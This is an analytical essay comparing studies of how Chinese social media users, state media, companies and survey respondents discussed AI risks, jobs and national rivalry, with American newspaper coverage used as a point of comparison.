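Censors seem to have left warnings about extinction alone, but such warnings were a small part of what Chinese people wrote about AI. Two teams of researchers have measured the rest, with results that seem to conflict. One team found almost no criticism of AI on Chinese social media, and the other found a great deal.

### 140,000 articles

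*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Jing Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020) used about 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018 to compare what was published about AI on WeChat and on People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper. The researchers expected writers on WeChat to challenge the official view.

The team used topic modelling because there were too many articles to read. The software groups words that tend to appear in the same articles and treats each group as a topic. It then estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic, with the shares adding up to 1. The researchers combined related topics into frames and added up their shares. For example, an article that scored 0.5 on investment, 0.3 on start-ups and 0.2 on privacy would score 0.8 on an economic frame. To measure tone, they divided the number of positive words by one more than the number of negative words,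 so an article with 12 positive and 3 negative words would score 3.

WeChat was "surprisingly similar" to People's Daily Online. Companies and government agencies dominated the discussion, wrote mostly about AI's economic potential and were strongly positive about it. The researchers found little critical debate. On People's Daily Online, they found no common topic about social or ethical problems, so they could not calculate an average share for that frame.

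These results show that criticism was rare, but they are weaker evidence about discussion of extinction in particular. The models had between 10 and 80 topics, and a subject needs many articles before it forms a topic of its own, so they would probably have put a few hundred essays on superintelligence into a larger topic, such as research or the future. The method also gives every article the same weight, however many people read it. A company's press release counted as much as an essay widely discussed on Zhihu.

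The similarity also does not show that WeChat writers were following the Party, because companies with AI products to sell would have written cheerful articles about them under any government.

Critical reporting became more visible soon after the period that Jing Zeng's team studied. A researcher writing in Sixth Tone worked with colleagues to collect 23 of the most influential investigative reports about AI published on WeChat between 2019 and 2023, most of them sceptical of the technology or hostile to it. In a topic model of 140,000 articles, 23 reports would have little effect on the results, although *Renwu*'s article on delivery riders showed how much influence a single report could have.

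### What worried writers on WeChat and Zhihu

Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied opinions about AI ethics rather than AI coverage in general. They searched WeChat and Zhihu for the Chinese terms for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", up to the end of 2020, and found 1,173 WeChat posts and 1,123 Zhihu threads. After removing duplicates, advertisements, news reports without opinions and very short answers, they had 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers, three for each of 124 questions. They read these texts themselves and recorded who wrote each one, whether the writer thought AI was mainly good or bad, and up to three reasons.

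Researchers wrote 47.1 per cent of the WeChat articles, and media and technology companies wrote most of the rest. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65.3 per cent of the answers. Government-affiliated accounts wrote 6.1 per cent of the texts on WeChat (including Party media) and 0.8 per cent on Zhihu.

| Share of | Category | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | AI mainly brings risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
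| Texts | Neutral, or both good and bad | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Texts | AI is mainly beneficial | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| Texts | No assessment | 28.1% | 6.5% |
| Concerns | Responsibility and liability | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Concerns | Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Concerns | Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Concerns | Humanity | 10.3% | 9.1% (probably a misprint) |
| Concerns | Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
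| Concerns | Employment | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Concerns | Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Concerns | Systems that nobody can explain | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| Concerns | Remainder | 9.3% | 46.4% |

The first four rows give shares of texts, and the others give shares of all the concerns that the researchers recorded. The 8 per cent for employment on WeChat therefore means that about one in twelve of the concerns in this collection of ethics articles was about jobs, not that 8 per cent of WeChat articles about AI discussed jobs. Writers count once for each concern they raise, so those who raise none are left out. Mao and Shi-Kupfer blur this distinction once, when they describe the 8 per cent as a share of articles.

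The figure of 9.1 per cent for humanity on Zhihu is probably wrong. It is lower than the WeChat figure, although Mao and Shi-Kupfer conclude that Zhihu writers put more emphasis on the future of humanity. They also call employment the second most frequent concern on Zhihu, yet none of the other figures is higher than the one for employment. The eight Zhihu figures total only 53.6 per cent, which would leave nearly half of the concerns in a ninth category that they do not discuss.

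A missing digit would explain all of this. If humanity's 9.1 per cent should be 49.1 per cent, humanity comes first, employment comes second and the ninth category shrinks to 6.4 per cent. The other seven Zhihu shares fit a total of 171 concerns, of which 20 would be about employment. 84 out of 171 is 49.1 per cent, but no whole number out of 171 gives 9.1 per cent. This is not proof, because the seven shares also fit a total of 342, which would allow 9.1 per cent.

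Zhihu users who discussed AI ethics worried about humanity four times as often as about jobs if 49.1 per cent is the correct figure, but slightly less often than about jobs if the printed figure is correct. About a tenth of the concerns on WeChat were for humanity, and there is no similar doubt about that figure.

Even a correct figure would not measure how much of the discussion was about extreme risk, because the category includes fears that AI will isolate people from one another or take the human touch out of medicine and teaching. It also leaves out some worries about conscious machines manipulating people, which Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted under "human autonomy". Nobody has published the share of discussion that was about extinction alone.

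Fears that AI would surpass people and threaten them were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018. The earliest thread the researchers found dates from 28 November 2014, more than two months before 谢熊猫君 posted the translation of Urban's essay. One user wrote in 2014 that he was not afraid of AI, because what is bound to come will come, and a civilisation that wants to last 100,000 years will probably have to move from carbon to silicon. In 2015, a user started a thread to ask why AI should be kind.

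WeChat writers were more likely to draw on books. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Harari's *Homo Deus* were among the works they cited frequently, according to Mao and Shi-Kupfer. This is the most direct evidence that Chinese writers used Bostrom's book, which Chinese reviewers seem to have largely ignored.

### Advice for workers

Jobs were the subject of 16.4 per cent of the Zhihu answers and 4 per cent of the WeChat articles. The scholars who wrote for WeChat were more interested in who is liable when a medical program makes a mistake. Most Zhihu users who discussed jobs expected AI to eliminate some, but they disagreed about how many new ones it would create.

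Some users drew on Marx. One argued in 2019 that capitalists would keep AI at a level neither too high nor too low, because workers without wages cannot buy anything. Without capitalists, he wrote, everyone could own the machines, wage labour would end, and people could elect the managers or let AI run things directly. Hao Jingfang's "Humanity's Island" had made this kind of AI rule frightening, but he treated it as an attractive possibility.

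The most common advice on Zhihu, at 28.3 per cent of all recommendations, was to improve oneself and adapt, for instance by learning programming. This is reasonable advice for someone whose job is at risk, but it would be useless against a machine that nobody can control. Either these writers were thinking mainly about work or they had not thought through the larger danger. WeChat writers most often wanted the state to act through laws and standards (31.2 per cent). Laws could at least apply to the companies that might build such a machine.

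### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Jing Zeng's team studied the typical article about AI, while Mao and Shi-Kupfer discarded most typical articles by searching for "ethics" and "morality" and removing news reports. If 1 per cent of 140,000 WeChat articles were critical, anyone reading at random would find little critical debate, but there would still be 1,400 critical articles, more than three times as many as Mao and Shi-Kupfer analysed. The studies also cover different periods, as Jing Zeng's team stopped in 2018, before Chinese academics published most of their work on AI ethics.

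The two search terms also leave out many posts that express worry, because people who ask whether robots will kill everyone, or who complain about a delivery app, may not mention ethics or morality. Mao and Shi-Kupfer acknowledge that they missed posts about specific uses such as facial recognition. They also note that paid commentators and covert propaganda influence Chinese social media, but nobody knows how many of the 767 texts came from such writers.

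Both methods are also bad at recognising jokes. Jeff Ding translated one in an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence [人工智障]*. The title is a pun that changes one character of the Chinese term for AI to turn "intelligence" into "mental disability". A humour blogger with more than 30 million Weibo followers had used it for a collection of AI failures that got over 100,000 views on WeChat. In one picture, a school's face scanner has labelled a dog a stranger to be blacklisted. The joke makes fun of surveillance while suggesting that the machines are too stupid to worry about. A word count might record it as negative, but it expresses almost the opposite of a fear of superintelligence.

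*Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) found a similar division between institutions and ordinary users in 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions wrote about complying with rules, while ordinary users expressed eight distinct emotions and relied especially on satire.

### What the public told pollsters

Surveys can include people who never write about AI, but they only measure answers to the questions asked. TechNode (2018) reported on a survey by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent in which almost 80 per cent of respondents saw AI as a threat to privacy and 32 per cent already felt that it threatened their work. The organisers published the results less than a year after the State Council's appeal to the media. The respondents knew AI mainly through products. Facial recognition was the best known use (68.8 per cent), followed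 by language recognition (63.1 per cent), so their answers are probably weak evidence of their views on general AI.

In the 2019 World Risk Poll, only 9 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that machines able to think and make decisions would mostly cause harm over the next twenty years. The pollsters called China the most enthusiastic country. Ding pointed out that they excluded Xinjiang and Tibet from the sample, and that 20 per cent of the Chinese respondents answered "don't know", far more than in the United States. He did not know whether the Chinese public was more optimistic than the American public.

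An American survey gives some reason for his caution. Gallup and Northeastern University's *Optimism and Anxiety* (2018) surveyed 3,297 adults by mail in the autumn of 2017. Of these, 77 per cent were positive about AI's effect on life and work over the next ten years, yet 73 per cent expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created. Only 23 per cent of workers worried about losing their own jobs. People can evidently welcome a technology and feel safe themselves while expecting it to put others out of work, so the 32 per cent in the Chinese survey could belong to an equally optimistic public.

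In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, about 68 per cent of respondents saw an existential risk in strong AI, though most still favoured developing it. When respondents described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned problems caused by a strong AI that people could not control, including the destruction of humanity. Many also mentioned unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. Respondents outside the AI field were more likely than AI specialists to see an existential risk.

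About 69 per cent thought strong AI could coexist harmoniously with people. Unless many respondents skipped a question, at least a third must have seen both an existential risk and the possibility of harmony. The two views are compatible, since a risk is only a possibility, but the overlap makes the 68 per cent figure for existential risk look less like a prediction of disaster.

The headline numbers of the World Risk Poll and this survey are easier to reconcile than they look, because the two covered different people and different periods. The poll asked a cross-section of the population about the next twenty years. Zeng and Sun asked a sample with many scientists and engineers about machines that most respondents did not expect before 2050. Neither survey asked people what they worried about most.

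A survey from April 2024, after the period covered here, did ask for a ranking. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published the answers of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. About 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. The students ranked AI with the wrong goals last as a cause of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, even though Xi had called for human control of AI six months earlier.

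Agreement in surveys can also mean very little. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports attitudes in nine countries on a scale from 1 to 7. Chinese respondents gave an average of 5.36 to the statement that AI would greatly expand China's economy, and 5.49 to the statement that machines must never decide over life and death without human control. Yet they gave 4.98, well above the midpoint, when asked how appropriate it was for an AI defence system to find and destroy enemy units without human intervention, which violates that principle. If people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, the figures for both optimism and fear would be too high.

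### Competition with other countries

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) say China's leaders began paying close attention to AI in 2017, when the State Council set the goal of leading the world by 2030. They say policy has shifted back and forth between growth and control, depending on how leaders judged China's technological position and economy. On this account, officials are least receptive to warnings when they think China is behind.

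Scientists who briefed the leaders framed AI the same way. In his 2018 lecture to the legislators, Tan asked how to choose a Chinese path in what he called a historical wave of AI development. He ended by discussing China's position, its problems and his proposed remedies.

The idea behind the competition frame is much older than the government's plan. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* quotes a Stalin-inspired saying, taught to Chinese schoolchildren, that backwardness invites beatings. Lin Longnian had used this idea against Jiang Xiaoyuan before the plan was released, so the view of AI as a race that China had to win did not depend on an official document.

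Lin's reply also shows that talk of extinction can lead to talk of rivalry without being replaced by it, since the question was whether to stop building machines that might wipe people out. Kai-Fu Lee's New York Times article is a better example of replacement, because he set that danger aside to write about jobs and dependent countries.

Ordinary users seem to have cared less than officials and investors about the AI race. Mao and Shi-Kupfer describe eight concerns, and China falling behind the United States is not among them. About 5 per cent of the WeChat articles were about autonomous weapons, and Zhihu users hardly mentioned military AI. *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2024), a study of Chinese social media from Tsinghua University's AI governance institute, compares 40,618 comments from before ChatGPT's launch at the end of November 2022 with 73,775 from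 after it. It finds that ChatGPT raised both hopes and fears and drew attention to national competition, and that the comments were abstract and grandiose in both periods.

### American newspapers

The only sign that jobs and rivalry crowded out talk of extinction is Mao and Shi-Kupfer's remark that Zhihu users worried most before 2018 about AI surpassing people. But Hawking's Beijing speech and both of AlphaGo's famous matches also took place before 2018, so the fear may have faded as these events left the news. In 2018, the revelation that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to influence voters also gave people interested in AI ethics a more concrete problem.

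The American press provides a rough comparison. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined 399 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, published in five large newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. The sample was proportional to the number of such articles in each newspaper and year. The main topic was business and the economy in 143 articles, science and technology in 96, and threats from AI in 34, or 8.5 per cent.

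The American journalists also discussed some dangers more precisely than others. The risks they mentioned most often were AI's technical shortcomings, job losses and privacy. They wrote about the threat to human existence in vague terms.

The 8.5 per cent is close to the 10.3 per cent for humanity on WeChat, but only the latter comes from articles that were already about ethics. Chuan and her colleagues counted all kinds of articles about AI, while Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted worries within ethics articles, which will normally give a much higher share. The 140,000 articles from WeChat and People's Daily Online are a fairer match for the American sample, and business came first in both.

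The larger difference is in how much the coverage criticised AI at all. Chuan and colleagues found at least one risk in 47.6 per cent of the American articles, while Jing Zeng and colleagues found little critical debate on WeChat. Professional journalists wrote the American articles and companies wrote many of those on WeChat, so there would be some gap even without censorship or official guidance. But coverage that seldom discussed any risk of AI was unlikely to discuss extinction often.

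Extinction was a minority subject in both countries, and there is little evidence that talk of jobs or rivalry reduced discussion of it in China. Zhihu users and survey respondents often raised jobs and the fate of humanity together. Business news took up far more space than either, even before the 2017 plan.
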